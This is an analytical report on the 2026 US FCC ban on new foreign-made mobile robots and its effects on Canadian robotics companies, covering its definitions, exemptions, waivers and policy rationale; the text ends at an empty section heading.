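# The US ban on foreign-made robots and Canadian robotics companies

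## The US ban on foreign-made robots and the Canadian warning

On July 28, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from receiving the approval that they, like most electronic devices, need before import, marketing or sale in the United States. The FCC regulates the country's radio, television and telephone networks. The ban covers humanoid robots, four-legged robot dogs, and simpler machines such as warehouse carriers, delivery robots and heavier robot vacuums. It applies to robots from every foreign country, including Canada.

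Most people read the ban as a move against China. The Associated Press noted in *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) that China holds an estimated 85 percent of the world market for humanoids. Beijing also saw the ban as aimed at China and complained that escalating restrictions threatened the stability of its relations with Washington.

Canadian companies took about a week to realize that the ban applied to them too. On August 6, *Trump's ban on foreign robots has Canada's tech leaders worried* (Smith, 2026), published by the business news site The Logic, reported that industry leaders feared the policy would slow their growth and push Canadian technology companies to move to the United States. Two days later, Global News' *Canadian robotics companies caught up in U.S. ban on foreign-made bots* reported companies' warnings that the new restrictions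 could shut them out of their largest market. These warnings were predictions, since the ban was less than two weeks old and no one could yet have counted lost sales.

This report examines whether the warnings were right, including how far the ban shuts Canadian companies out of the United States, and what those companies can do about it. How the ban affects a robot depends on whether the robot moves, when the FCC approved it, where its maker builds it and whether the US government grants an exemption. Understanding these conditions requires knowing why a communications regulator has any say over robots.

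### Why a communications regulator can stop a robot

Nearly every electronic device emits radio energy, either on purpose (a Wi-Fi chip) or as a by-product (a processor or motor controller). Because a badly built device can interfere with others, the FCC requires an equipment authorization, its approval of a particular device model, before that model can go on the market. The law firm Wiley, in its *Covered List Roundup* of October 27, 2026, says the requirement applies to virtually all products that emit radio energy, intentionally or not. A robot controlled over Wi-Fi therefore needs an authorization, and one controlled over a network cable normally would too, because its electronics also emit radio energy.

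This is normally a technical requirement. The maker has the model tested, applies, and gets an authorization tied to an FCC identification number. The agency does not consider whether the country of manufacture is friendly to the United States.

The Covered List is the FCC's list of equipment and services that US national security authorities have judged to pose an unacceptable risk to the country or its people. In the public notice announcing the robot ban, the FCC (2026) cited an existing rule, section 2.903(a), that bars listed equipment from authorization. A companion rule requires every applicant to certify that its product is not on the list. The FCC could therefore ban the robots by adding one entry to the list, without writing a robot law or examining any robots. A listed robot cannot be authorized, and without authorization it cannot legally be imported, marketed or sold.

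The FCC also could not have added that line on its own. It acted on a National Security Determination that an interagency body convened by the White House had sent it the day before. The determination cited dependence on foreign supply chains and the danger that someone might spy through a connected robot or take control of it.

The penalties are serious enough that no established company is likely to risk violating the ban. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), lists fines, cease-and-desist orders, seizure of the equipment and, for willful violations, possible criminal prosecution. A Canadian maker therefore needs authorization before its first shipment.

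### Fixed robots and mobile robots

The first distinction to make about a robot is whether it is fixed or mobile. A fixed robot works from one spot, such as the jointed arm bolted to the floor of a car assembly line, which swings around to weld or lift. A mobile robot, such as a robot vacuum, moves across the ground.

The ban covers "advanced robotic devices", which roughly means connected robots that move on the ground, sense their surroundings and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (about 2 kilograms). It does not cover fixed robots for industrial or medical use. The weight includes any docking station, so the ban can cover a light household vacuum with a heavy dock. Campbell (2026) pointed out in *The US government's robot ban also includes vacuums*, published on the technology site Engadget a day after the decision, that a robot does not have to walk on two legs to fall under the ban.

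People probably missed this because the FCC's fact sheet gave humanoids and quadrupeds as its examples of mobile robots. Factories and warehouses more commonly use autonomous mobile robots, which carry bins or pallets and find their own way across the floor. If a factory manager ordered a welding arm and a pallet carrier from the same foreign supplier, and both were new models, the ban would block only the carrier.

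The FCC has since taken a broad view of what counts as mobile. On August 20 it updated its guidance on automated guided vehicles, the older kind of warehouse carrier that follows a set path instead of choosing its own. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) that the agency confirmed these vehicles may fall within the definition despite their fixed routes, because they operate at a distance from a human supervisor. Morrison Foerster also sees some doubt about whether the definition covers nominally fixed robots that a user can reposition.

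The ban's coverage of industrial robots matters more to Canada than its coverage of humanoids. TP7 AI Robotics, one of the companies in Smith's report, builds mobile robots for factory work, and a ban limited to walking robots might well have left it unaffected.

### New models only

The ban does not require stores to stop selling the foreign robots they already carry, or warehouses to switch off the ones they own. The word "ban" suggests otherwise, and this is the most common misreading of the rule. The Associated Press included the word "new" in its first sentence but not in its headline, which is all many readers will have seen.

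According to the fact sheet the FCC (2026) published with the decision, owners can keep using the robots they have, and retailers can keep importing and selling models the agency had already authorized. The ban does not affect sales to the federal government or its agencies, even though it rests on national security. The FCC also granted a waiver that lets makers keep sending software and firmware updates to their authorized robots until at least January 1, 2029.

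The rule depends on when a robot model was authorized. In *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis advises clients that a company should not assume it can sell a model that had no authorization by July 28, even if it had finished the design, built a batch and stored it in a warehouse before then.

A hypothetical Ontario company whose warehouse carrier was authorized in 2025 could still ship that carrier to Ohio in 2027, and its American customers could keep using the ones they own. But a successor with better sensors and a new radio would be a new model and need its own authorization. If the company built it in Ontario, the FCC could not authorize it unless the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) first granted an exemption, known as a Conditional Approval. Even a modest hardware change to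 the old carrier could be blocked in the same way. Morrison Foerster therefore advises companies to worry more about their refresh cycles than about their current stock.

The ban therefore hurts companies at different speeds. A firm with authorized models may notice little effect in 2026 but more each year after, as competitors building in the United States release newer robots and it cannot. How much time it has depends on how quickly its existing robots go out of date. A start-up whose first product has no authorization is shut out immediately. TP7 was in this position in August, when it was introducing its robots to American factories through pilot programs and did not yet have FCC approval for them. The August warnings are therefore most credible when they come from young companies.

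### From drones to robots, and after

The Covered List originally targeted particular companies that US authorities considered a risk. Its first entries, in March 2021, concerned five Chinese companies, including the telecommunications maker Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. Later entries added the Russian software firm Kaspersky and several Chinese carriers. Canadian robot makers could ignore these entries. At the end of 2025, the FCC began listing whole categories of product by where they come from. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats this shift away from listing particular high-risk suppliers as the key change. It is also the key change for Canada, because a robot built there is now listed by default, even if no one has alleged anything against its maker.

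The main steps so far:

- December 22, 2025: the FCC lists foreign-made drones and their critical components.
- March 23, 2026: it lists foreign-made consumer routers, the boxes that connect a home to the internet.
- July 28, 2026: it lists foreign-made advanced robotic devices, together with power inverters, which convert electric current between its direct and alternating forms.
- August 6 and 8, 2026: The Logic and Global News report the Canadian warnings.
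- September 9, 2026: the FCC (2026) announces the first exemptions for robots, covering four models from the Swedish company Husqvarna.
- October 22, 2026: the FCC grants the chipmaker Intel a one-year waiver, as Reuters reported in *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026).
- October 28, 2026: a presidential proclamation follows under Section 232, the US trade law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds, and brings tariffs into the matter.

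The Intel waiver relaxes a particular rule but leaves the robot on the Covered List, whereas the Husqvarna exemptions take robots off the list, so that their maker can seek authorizations as before. Wiley, writing five days after the Intel decision, described that week's robot waiver as the first to permit hardware changes to a robot authorized before the ban. The waiver is narrow, but it eases the restriction to which established makers are most exposed.

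The FCC has since continued to grant exemptions for other products. By late November, it had granted conditional exemptions for consumer routers from Zyxel and EnGenius, according to Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*.

The earlier listings give Canadian companies some reason to hope for a softer rule. About two weeks after listing drones, the FCC exempted certain products, including drones that met a test of American content. It narrowed the inverter entry on August 20, less than a month after making it. But when the FCC published the updated list on September 9, the wording on robots had not changed since July 28. Only four robots, all made by Husqvarna, were exempt, and no Canadian robot maker had an exemption.

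## How the ban was made and why it covers every country

The FCC added robots to the Covered List under section 2 of the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. The FCC says the Act requires it to implement national security authorities' determinations. A Canadian company that thinks the rule is wrong therefore gains little by persuading the FCC.

### Two days in July

The Act lets an interagency group like the one the White House convened make findings for the list if the group has the appropriate national security expertise. Wiley noted in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) that the FCC did not name the group.

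On July 27, 2026, the group sent the FCC two National Security Determinations, one on robots and one on power inverters. In the robot determination, the group called for listing all foreign-produced advanced robotic devices, except any device or class that the Department of War clears.

In its notice of July 28, the FCC found that this document was a "specific determination" of unacceptable risk under section 2, and concluded that the law required it to list the robots. It took its definitions of "foreign-produced" and "advanced robotic devices" from the determination. The agency's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau issued the notice without a vote of the commissioners. The law firm Sidley explains in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) that the FCC treats such listings as mandatory once it receives a qualifying determination. The agency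 therefore had no occasion to consider whether Canadian robots were as risky as Chinese ones.

The ban took effect immediately. The law firm Pillsbury contrasts it with another recent FCC notice, on "military-grade" foreign drones, in which the agency only proposed to stop imports of models it had already approved. The FCC did not invite comment in the robot notice, and the one day between the determination and the listing left no time for a comment period. Companies can comment on separate rule changes that the FCC proposed in July. According to Wiley, one of those changes would apply the robot ban's test of foreign production to the other product categories on the list, but the proposal would leave the robot listing in place.

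No company appears to have challenged the robot listing in court by early December 2026. In the closest case, the Chinese drone maker DJI asked the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit on February 20, 2026, to review the December 2025 drone listing. A DJI spokesperson called that listing "procedurally and substantively flawed", Commercial UAV News reported. DJI argues that the FCC exceeded its authority under the statute and violated the Fifth Amendment, according to Tom's Guide's *FCC "exceeded its statutory authority" claims DJI in lawsuit*. The FCC used the same statute against robots, so a ruling that the statute does not allow the drone listing could weaken the robot ban as well. A ruling about how the government treated DJI in particular would help a Canadian robot maker much less.

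### The case against foreign robots

The interagency group gave two reasons for the ban. It found that foreign-produced robots create a supply chain vulnerability that could disrupt the American economy and national security, and a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure and people's safety.

The supply chain argument is that if American factories and military suppliers rely on foreign robots, a foreign government, a war or a trade dispute could cut them off from replacements and spare parts. Engadget's *The US is banning foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters* quotes the group on the need for a "secure domestic supply chain and industrial base" for robots. It also reports that the government tied the ban to the White House's 2025 national security strategy, which calls for bringing industrial production back to the United States.

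The cybersecurity argument is about robots already in American buildings. Emerson Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, supports the ban and explains the worry in *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*. A connected robot constantly senses its surroundings, takes commands and updates over a network, and can move around. Alden argues that requiring makers to keep robots' data in the United States would therefore not be enough. It would make spying harder, but a hostile maker could still switch a robot off, withhold its updates or take control of it.

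The group backed this argument with incidents. The law firm K&L Gates describes three of them in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026):

- In early 2026, someone discovered a flaw that gave remote access to thousands of household robots around the world, reportedly as many as 7,000. An intruder could watch live camera feeds, listen through the microphones and see detailed maps of people's homes.
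- In September 2025, an exploit came to light that let an attacker take over a robot and use it to scan for others nearby. Public reports said it affected fleets of robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs. The determination raised the prospect of a "humanoid botnet", in which one hijacked robot infects the next without further help from the attacker.
- In April 2025, a report identified a possible backdoor in foreign-made robot dogs, meaning a hidden way in that may have been there when the robots left the factory. It gave remote access to the camera and full control of the machine.

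The household case also explains why the ban covers vacuums. Sidley points out that consumer robots were intended targets.

These incidents are good evidence that connected robots can be dangerously insecure, but weaker evidence that foreign production is the cause. A flaw that lets a stranger look through the cameras of thousands of vacuum cleaners is usually an engineering mistake, which an American company could also make. If a maker installs a backdoor on purpose, however, it matters a great deal which government the maker answers to. Only the April 2025 report describes anything of that kind, and only as a possibility. K&L Gates's account of the three incidents does not mention a Canadian robot.

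### From company names to places of production

Officials have to reach a judgment about a company before they can list it by name. The 2021 entry for Huawei, for example, covers telecommunications equipment that Huawei produces or provides, wherever it is made, but not equipment from Huawei's competitors.

The drone listing of December 2025 reversed this. For drones, and later for routers, a White House group made a finding about a whole category of product, and the FCC acted on the next working day. The router determination came on Friday, March 20, 2026, and the listing on Monday, March 23, according to Blake Reed's *FCC Adds Foreign-Made Routers to Covered List for National Security Reasons*. By July, the government had a routine for banning a category of foreign electronics.

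The definition of foreign production did change along the way. Sidley compares the entries:

| Product | Date of listing | What made it foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and their critical components | December 22, 2025 | Production in a foreign country, with no further definition |
| Consumer routers | March 23, 2026 | Any major stage of production abroad, including design and development |
| Power inverters and advanced robotic devices | July 28, 2026 | Failure to qualify as a domestic end product, which requires manufacture in the United States and mostly American components by cost |

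Canadian engineers fare better under the newest definition than under the one for routers. A robot designed in Waterloo and built in Ohio can qualify as American if enough of its parts are American. Canadian factories don't benefit from the definition, though, and Canadian parts makers benefit little. American military purchasing rules contain a version of the parts test that also counts parts from partner countries, but Sidley notes that the robot determination uses the general version, which counts only American parts.

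Listing products by where they are made also has milder side effects than listing companies by name. The FCC said that the rules and programs for companies "identified" on the Covered List do not apply to makers of robots and inverters. According to Wiley, these include extra filing requirements and limits on doing business with some FCC-regulated firms. A Canadian robot maker is not blacklisted as a company, as Huawei is, and its other products keep whatever access they had.

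The ban does not depend on the manufacturer's nationality. Alden observes that an American company manufacturing abroad may fall under the ban while a foreign-owned company manufacturing in the United States may not. Taken literally, the rule would allow a Chinese-owned plant in Ohio to introduce new robots if it used enough American parts, but would not allow a Canadian-owned plant in Ontario to do so.

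This is the main reason the ban reaches allies. Its drafters wrote a test based on place that only the United States passes, and left it to the exemption process to distinguish allies from rivals. Morrison Foerster reports that the companies exempted in other product categories have mostly been headquartered or legally based in the United States or allied countries. Companies from allied countries get their advantage through exemptions, which each company must apply for and which are decided case by case.

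### Measures that name their targets

The US government has restricted connected machines before without including its allies. The closest example is the Commerce Department's connected vehicle rule, since modern cars, like mobile robots, move, carry sensors and connect to a network. The robot ban's definition is partly taken from that rule. According to Sidley, Commerce restricted only products with a link to China or Russia and gave the industry time to adjust. The software prohibitions begin with model year 2027, and those on connectivity hardware begin with model year 2030. The robot ban applies to Canadian robot makers too, and it gave them no such delay.

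Peter Jeydel, a lawyer at Troutman, argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the FCC's recent actions raise serious questions about the future of the Commerce office responsible for technology linked to foreign adversaries. The FCC's new category listings do not depend on a link to an adversary, which the Commerce office must find before it acts.

Congress's major proposals on robots in 2026 have all been narrower than the ban. Two share the name GUARD Act, which has caused some confusion.

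The U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026* (2026) is the bill closest to the ban. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, introduced it with a Republican and a Democratic colleague. It would use the same Covered List. A national security agency would have a year to decide whether humanoid and four-legged robots from certain foreign companies pose an unacceptable risk. If no agency decided in time, the FCC would have to list them anyway. These companies are the ones with headquarters in a "country of concern" or under its government's control, along with their affiliates, joint venture partners and firms that share or license technology with them. Under its final clause, the bill does not apply to any other country, including NATO allies. Canada is a NATO ally, and its warehouse carriers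 would be outside the bill anyway, because the bill covers only humanoid and four-legged robots.

The other GUARD Act is the Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act, a section of the annual defense bill. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains that it would stop the Department of Defense from buying humanoid robots produced by foreign adversaries but would not restrict private buyers. Cleary expects it to have limited practical effect because other restrictions on military purchasing already apply.

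Republican Tom Cotton and Democratic leader Chuck Schumer proposed the *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* in the Senate. According to Cotton's office, the bill would bar the federal government from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, made by "foreign entities of concern".

| Measure | Whose robots or vehicles | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
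| FCC robot listing | Every foreign country's | New models on the commercial market | In force since July 28 |
| Connected vehicle rule | Those with a link to China or Russia | Vehicle software and connectivity hardware | In force, with a phase-in by model year |
| Moolenaar's GUARD Act | Companies tied to countries of concern | New humanoids and quadrupeds, through the Covered List | Introduced June 3; subcommittee hearing July 22; no later action reported |
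| GUARD Act in the defense bill | Foreign adversaries' | Military purchases of humanoids | Passed the House July 22; not law |
| American Security Robotics Act | Foreign entities of concern | Federal purchase and use of ground robots | Introduced March 26; sent to a Senate committee; no later action reported |

The defense bill is the one most likely to advance, since Congress passes one every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. In early December, the Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still debating what to add. It is uncertain whether the final text will include the robot section.

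The two purchasing bills would close a gap in the FCC's rules, which still allow federal agencies to buy new Chinese robots that farmers and warehouses cannot. Neither bill would loosen the ban or change anything for Canadian suppliers.

The timing suggests that the executive branch deliberately went further than Moolenaar's bill. House members held their hearing on the bill on July 22, six days before the ban. Robbins (2026), the head of the main American trade group for uncrewed vehicles, urged the committee to advance it and asked for restrictions based on risk. The administration therefore already had a bipartisan bill to draw on, with industry support, that used the Covered List and exempted allies. It instead issued a rule that covered many more kinds of robot and exempted no country.

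### How much of the market is Chinese

A rule against China alone would have covered most of the world's humanoids. The Associated Press estimates the Chinese share at 85 percent. At the July 22 hearing, Robbins put it at roughly 90 percent, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). A figure of about 95 percent also circulates, but it is hard to trace to a count.

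The estimates probably conflict less than they seem to. Companies shipped few humanoids before 2025, so one manufacturer's good year can move the share by several points. The share also depends on whether an analyst counts robots shipped, robots in use or revenue, and whether the total includes robot dogs. Until someone publishes a count behind the 95 percent, "85 to 90 percent" is the safer description. The 89 percent that The Washington Times (2026) reported is China's share of the critical minerals that go into advanced robots, not of robot sales.

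None of these figures covers warehouse carriers, lawn mowers or delivery robots. If China makes at least 85 percent of humanoids, extending the ban to other countries adds at most 15 percent of that market, part of which is American. The extension matters much more for other mobile robots, such as those TP7 and Husqvarna build.

### Does the argument hold for Canada?

A ban on China alone would be easy to evade if it depended only on where a robot comes from. A Chinese company could ship its robots in pieces to Mexico, Vietnam or Canada, assemble them there and export them as that country's products. Defenders of the worldwide rule could cite this problem, but Moolenaar's bill addresses it by basing the ban on who controls the company, and its definition extends to joint ventures and technology licenses. A Chinese firm's assembly plant in Ontario would fall under that definition, while an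 independent Canadian manufacturer would not. Under the FCC's rule, a Chinese company can still avoid the ban by building in the United States with enough American parts.

Another argument for covering allied countries is that their robots may contain Chinese parts. A Canadian carrier could well contain a Chinese battery, laser scanner or radio module, and a compromised radio is just as dangerous in a Canadian robot as in a Chinese one. But American robots have the same weakness. The Washington Times reported that American manufacturers rely heavily on Chinese supply chains. Under the ban's test, foreign parts can make up to about a third of a robot's component cost without making the robot foreign, regardless of which foreign country the parts come from or what they do. A radio module is cheap, so a Chinese one would hardly affect the calculation.

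The FCC already has a tool that fits this problem better. According to K&L Gates, a July 22 order denies authorization to any device containing a logic-bearing component, roughly a part that processes data, from a company on the Covered List. The order applies to these parts wherever the robot comes from. It covers only companies the government has already listed, but the government could list more.

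The cybersecurity case against Canada is weak. A robot's nationality makes it dangerous only if someone can force its maker to misuse it. Canada belongs to NATO and to the Five Eyes, a group of five English-speaking countries that share intelligence, and it is hard to imagine Ottawa ordering a Kitchener company to spy on an Ohio warehouse. A criminal or a Chinese intelligence officer might hack a badly designed Canadian robot, but they might hack a badly designed American one too, and the ban does not require American makers to prove that their robots are secure. The best counterargument is that US authorities can more easily inspect a factory on their own soil and compel its owners to fix a flaw. That is true, and it would justify security checks on Canadian robots, but it is not nearly enough to justify presuming that all of them are an unacceptable risk.

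Some analysts who take a hard line on China also treat allied suppliers separately. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that often calls for tougher policy toward Beijing, submitted a public comment on industrial robots to the Commerce Department (FDD, 2025). It attributed the American trade deficit in these robots mainly to decades of specialization among close allies and to foreign investment in the United States. It saw the security risk in Chinese products, which it feared would undercut traditional suppliers such as Germany and Japan. Industrial robots are mostly fixed, and the ban does not cover fixed robots, but the same reasoning applies to mobile ones.

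The worldwide rule is at least consistent with the remaining concern, dependence on foreign supply. If the goal is for the United States to be able to build its own robots, a Canadian factory is no substitute for an American one, however friendly Canada may be. Alden also reads the rule this way. He calls its application to all foreign production more ambitious than reducing reliance on China, and takes this as a sign that the Department of War had industrial policy in mind. The trade publication IMPO reported in *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* that some see the ban as "market protectionism" more than security.

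The supply argument is stronger against China than against Canada. China could deliberately cut off robots or parts in a crisis over Taiwan, and the lost supply would be hard to replace because China dominates humanoids. A deliberate Canadian cutoff is much less likely, and Canadian suppliers would be useful to the United States if Chinese ones disappeared. Alden himself wants American manufacturers to get exemptions for robots with parts from "secure allied suppliers", so he accepts that allied supply is safer than Chinese supply.

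A Canadian company could answer the cybersecurity concern with a code audit, a list of its suppliers and an American data center, but it can answer the concern about dependence only by moving production to the United States. Morrison Foerster reports that the Department of War will weigh both concerns when it considers an exemption, including whether the applicant is committed to manufacturing in the United States.

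## Which robots are banned and which can still be sold

Whether the ban covers a robot built in Canada depends on what kind of machine it is and whether the FCC authorized the model before July 28, 2026. If the ban does not cover its robot, a Canadian company does not need to move production or apply for an exemption.

### The definition

The law firm Steptoe reproduces the definition almost word for word. An advanced robotic device is a "mechanical mobile device" that meets all of these conditions:

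- It is capable of "locomotion, obstacle avoidance, navigation, or movement on the ground".
- It works away from the person who runs or oversees it, by following commands, reacting to what its sensors detect, or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds, including any ground station or docking station.
- It has a sensor that can perceive its surroundings.
- It has a component that can connect it to a network, by wire or wirelessly, at 200 kilobits per second or more in either direction.
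- It has software, on board or running elsewhere, that controls its autonomous navigation or movement perception, its data collection, or its remote command and control.

The ban covers only robots that meet all of these conditions, but nearly all commercial mobile robots will meet them. Ordinary Wi-Fi, for example, is many times faster than the required connection speed.

The ban's definition of a robot includes remotely operated machines as well as autonomous ones. A sewer inspection crawler that a worker steers from a van on the street counts because it operates at a distance from its operator, but a floor scrubber with a driver in the seat does not. Some scrubbers can run with or without a driver, and a maker should assume that the driverless mode brings the machine under the ban.

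The network condition is the easiest one to design around. A floor cleaner with no network connection is outside the ban, whatever its weight. This would not help most makers of warehouse carriers, because their robots receive orders and avoid each other over a network. For now, a maker might be able to avoid the ban by shipping the robot without a radio and letting the customer install one, because the robot definition covers a machine that "contains" a connection. But a similar gap in the power inverter entry lasted less than a month. Crowell & Moring report that since August 20 that entry has also covered inverters designed to accept a connectivity part, even if the part is missing.

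Sidley concludes that the ban does not cover parts sold on their own, such as actuators or batteries, because the Covered List includes critical components in its entry for drones but not in its entry for robots. A Canadian company can therefore keep selling motors or laser scanners to American robot makers, but those parts will count as foreign when the makers work out whether their robots are American.

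### The exclusions

The definition leaves out six kinds of machine even if they meet every condition:

- connected vehicles of any weight
- vehicles that operate only on a rail line
- drones and other uncrewed aircraft
- underwater vehicles that can operate without a person aboard
- medical devices, as US food and drug law defines them
- fixed robots intended for industrial or medical use.

In *FCC Covered List Expands to include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, Kerai (2026) recommends checking the conditions before the exclusions. Kerai runs the telecommunications certification programs at Nemko, a testing and certification company. Pillsbury points out that an excluded machine may still face other restrictions, as foreign drones do.

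The ban excludes connected vehicles, which the definition quoted by Kerai limits to those manufactured primarily for public streets, roads and highways. A driverless highway truck is therefore outside the ban, even if it exceeds the 10,000-pound ceiling in the Commerce Department's own vehicle rule. A driverless mining truck or farm tractor is not excluded, and it appears to meet all the ban's conditions. In its August guidance, the FCC applied the same distinction to automated guided vehicles, which are not made primarily for public roads.

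The medical exclusion depends on a machine's legal classification, not on where it is used. Surgical robots and powered wheelchairs qualify, but a robot that carries meals and linen around a hospital normally would not, because it does not diagnose or treat anyone.

### Common products

The table shows how these rules apply to new models built in Canada. The mobile robots in it are assumed to weigh more than 4.4 pounds and to have a sensor and software.

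| Robot | Does the ban cover it? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse carrier that finds its own way | Yes | It crosses the floor without a driver and is connected to a network |
| Commercial floor-cleaning robot | Yes, if connected | The network connection |
| Humanoid that walks or rolls | Yes | It moves on the ground, and the definition names humanoids |
| Sidewalk delivery robot | Yes | It moves without a driver and is not a road vehicle |
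| Welding arm bolted to a factory floor | No | The exclusion for fixed industrial robots |
| Arm on a self-driving base | Yes | The base moves, so the arm is no longer fixed |
| Arm on a cart that workers push | Doubtful, probably not | It cannot move itself, but it is not quite fixed either |
| Surgical robot | No | The exclusion for medical devices |
| Driverless highway truck | No | The exclusion for connected vehicles |
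| Driverless mining truck | Doubtful, probably yes | It is not made primarily for public roads |

Morrison Foerster warned about robots that are nominally fixed but easy to reposition. An arm on a cart is one example, since a small factory might wheel it from a drill press to a packing table during the day. Such an arm does not fit the exclusion for a "fixed, stationary, non-mobile robot" well. But it is probably outside the ban anyway, because the ban covers only machines that meet all its conditions, and an arm that someone has to push is hard to describe as capable of locomotion.

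The ban would cover the same arm if it were mounted on a self-driving base. A Canadian arm maker could avoid the ban by selling only the arm to an American company that builds the base and assembles the robot. The arm would then enter the US as a fixed robot or a part. Whether the finished robot counted as American would depend on where the American company built it and what its parts cost.

Other cases are harder to call:

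- A humanoid torso on a fixed pedestal does not move across the ground, so it is probably outside the ban. But the definition names humanoids as covered, and the fixed-robot exclusion does not list them among its examples.
- Some warehouses use shuttles that run on rails inside the storage racks. "Rail line" usually means a railway, and it is unclear whether a few meters of track in a warehouse would count.
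- The exclusions cover underwater vehicles but not uncrewed boats that float on the surface. A boat does not move on the ground, and Sidley reads the definition as limited to ground-mobile machines, so boats are probably outside it.

The applicant must certify that its product is not on the Covered List, so it has to make the first judgment about whether the product is covered. The FCC said its staff would advise applicants, test laboratories and certification bodies on the new entries, so a company that is unsure about its robot should ask before certifying it.

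### Models the FCC had already authorized

Makers can keep importing and selling, in any quantity, models that the FCC authorized before July 28, 2026. Wiley explains that they can also keep producing them unless the FCC revokes or limits the authorization.

A model that was finished but not yet authorized has no such protection. According to Morrison Foerster, the model needed all its required FCC authorizations by that date. Many robot makers buy radio modules that already have FCC approval, but the finished robot may need its own authorization.

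According to Kerai, that authorization can be either a formal grant or a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, in which the responsible company itself declares that the device meets the FCC's technical rules. Sidley advises companies to check each model and FCC identification number separately. Two robots sold under the same name can contain different radios, and one may have protection while the other does not.

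### Permissive changes

Robot makers usually modify a model during the years it is on sale, to fix bugs and replace parts that suppliers no longer produce. FCC rules normally allow many of these modifications, known as permissive changes, without a new authorization. A Class I change does not degrade the technical characteristics that the maker reported to the FCC and generally requires no filing. For a Class II change, the maker must send test results and wait for the FCC to accept them before selling the modified device.

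In October 2025 the FCC barred companies from changing previously authorized equipment on the Covered List, and the rule took effect that December. When the FCC added robots to the list in July, makers could keep selling the models it had already authorized but could no longer change them, even to send out a security patch. For example, the rule would have stopped a maker from fixing a flaw that let someone watch people through a robot vacuum's camera.

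This is why, on the day of the ban, the FCC granted a waiver for software and firmware updates that runs until at least January 1, 2029. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) limits the waiver to updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". These include all updates that keep the robots working, such as security patches and changes that make them compatible with new operating systems. Drone makers waited about a month after their listing for a similar waiver, which originally ran until January 2027. In May, the FCC extended it to 2029.

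It is less clear whether the waiver covers updates that add new abilities. An update that helps a warehouse carrier robot avoid people plausibly mitigates harm. An update that lets it unload trucks would be harder to justify as mitigating harm, and the robot does not need it to keep working. Wiley says software changes outside the blanket waiver need a separate waiver. That requirement could become a serious limit, since better AI models are one of the main ways to improve robots customers already own.

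The FCC's waiver covers software and firmware changes, not hardware changes. The agency justified the waiver as a way to keep existing devices safe and working, and did not separately explain why it left hardware out. One likely reason is that a broad hardware waiver would let a maker turn an old robot into a new one, part by part, under the old authorization.

Advisers differ on how strict the hardware rule is. Kerai says a model loses its protection if the maker changes a physical logic-bearing component, roughly a part that processes data. Wiley says makers need a separate waiver for hardware changes in general. Wiley's reading fits the FCC's text better, because the waiver makes no exception for simple parts. A cautious maker would therefore not assume it can replace an antenna or a motor without a separate waiver.

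Separate waivers may be fairly easy to get. Wiley reports that the FCC routinely granted them for routers, and that a producer, its customer or a trade association can request one. The record for robots is much shorter, and Intel's one-year waiver in October is the main precedent.

### How a product line ages out

Suppose a Quebec company makes a floor-scrubbing robot that the FCC authorized in March 2025, and sells 400 a year in the United States.

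- **July 28, 2026:** The ban takes effect. The company keeps selling the robot as before.
- **September 2026:** An engineer finds a security flaw. The company sends a patch to every robot, which the software waiver allows.
- **March 2027:** The supplier of the robot's Wi-Fi chip stops making it. Using a different chip would be a hardware change, so the company buys the last 1,000 chips while it considers asking for a waiver.
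- **January 1, 2028:** The deadline for exemption applications passes. The company has not applied, because the robot is still selling well.
- **June 2028:** The company launches a successor that cleans faster and costs less to run. It can sell the new robot in Canada and Europe but not in the United States.
- **January 1, 2029:** The software waiver may end. If the FCC does not extend it, the company can no longer patch the robots its American customers own.
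- **September 2029:** The company runs out of chips and stops making the old model.

At the end, the authorization is still valid, but the company no longer has a robot to sell under it. The chip is the problem a maker can do most about. With a hardware waiver in 2027, the company could have kept producing the old model, though it would still have competed with newer American robots. An exemption for the successor would have solved the larger problem, but the company needed to apply while its sales still looked healthy.

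### Testing and federal sales

A company can import some unauthorized robots into the United States for research and development, but not for sale. According to Wiley, the FCC's import rules allow up to 4,000 units. The FCC has proposed cutting this limit to 40 for equipment on the Covered List. Forty robots would be enough for most laboratory work, but a large warehouse trial could need more.

Permission to import a robot also does not include permission to operate it. With limited exceptions, the FCC prohibits anyone from operating a radio device without authorization. A start-up that wants to put unapproved robots in a customer's factory would need to satisfy both the import and operating rules, and a paid pilot may not count as a test.

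The FCC also exempted federal government purchases from the ban. A Canadian company could therefore offer a new inspection robot to the US Army but not to a power company. The exemption does not appear to help with sales to state police forces, private universities, factories, shops or contractors buying for their own warehouses.

### How secure the old authorizations are

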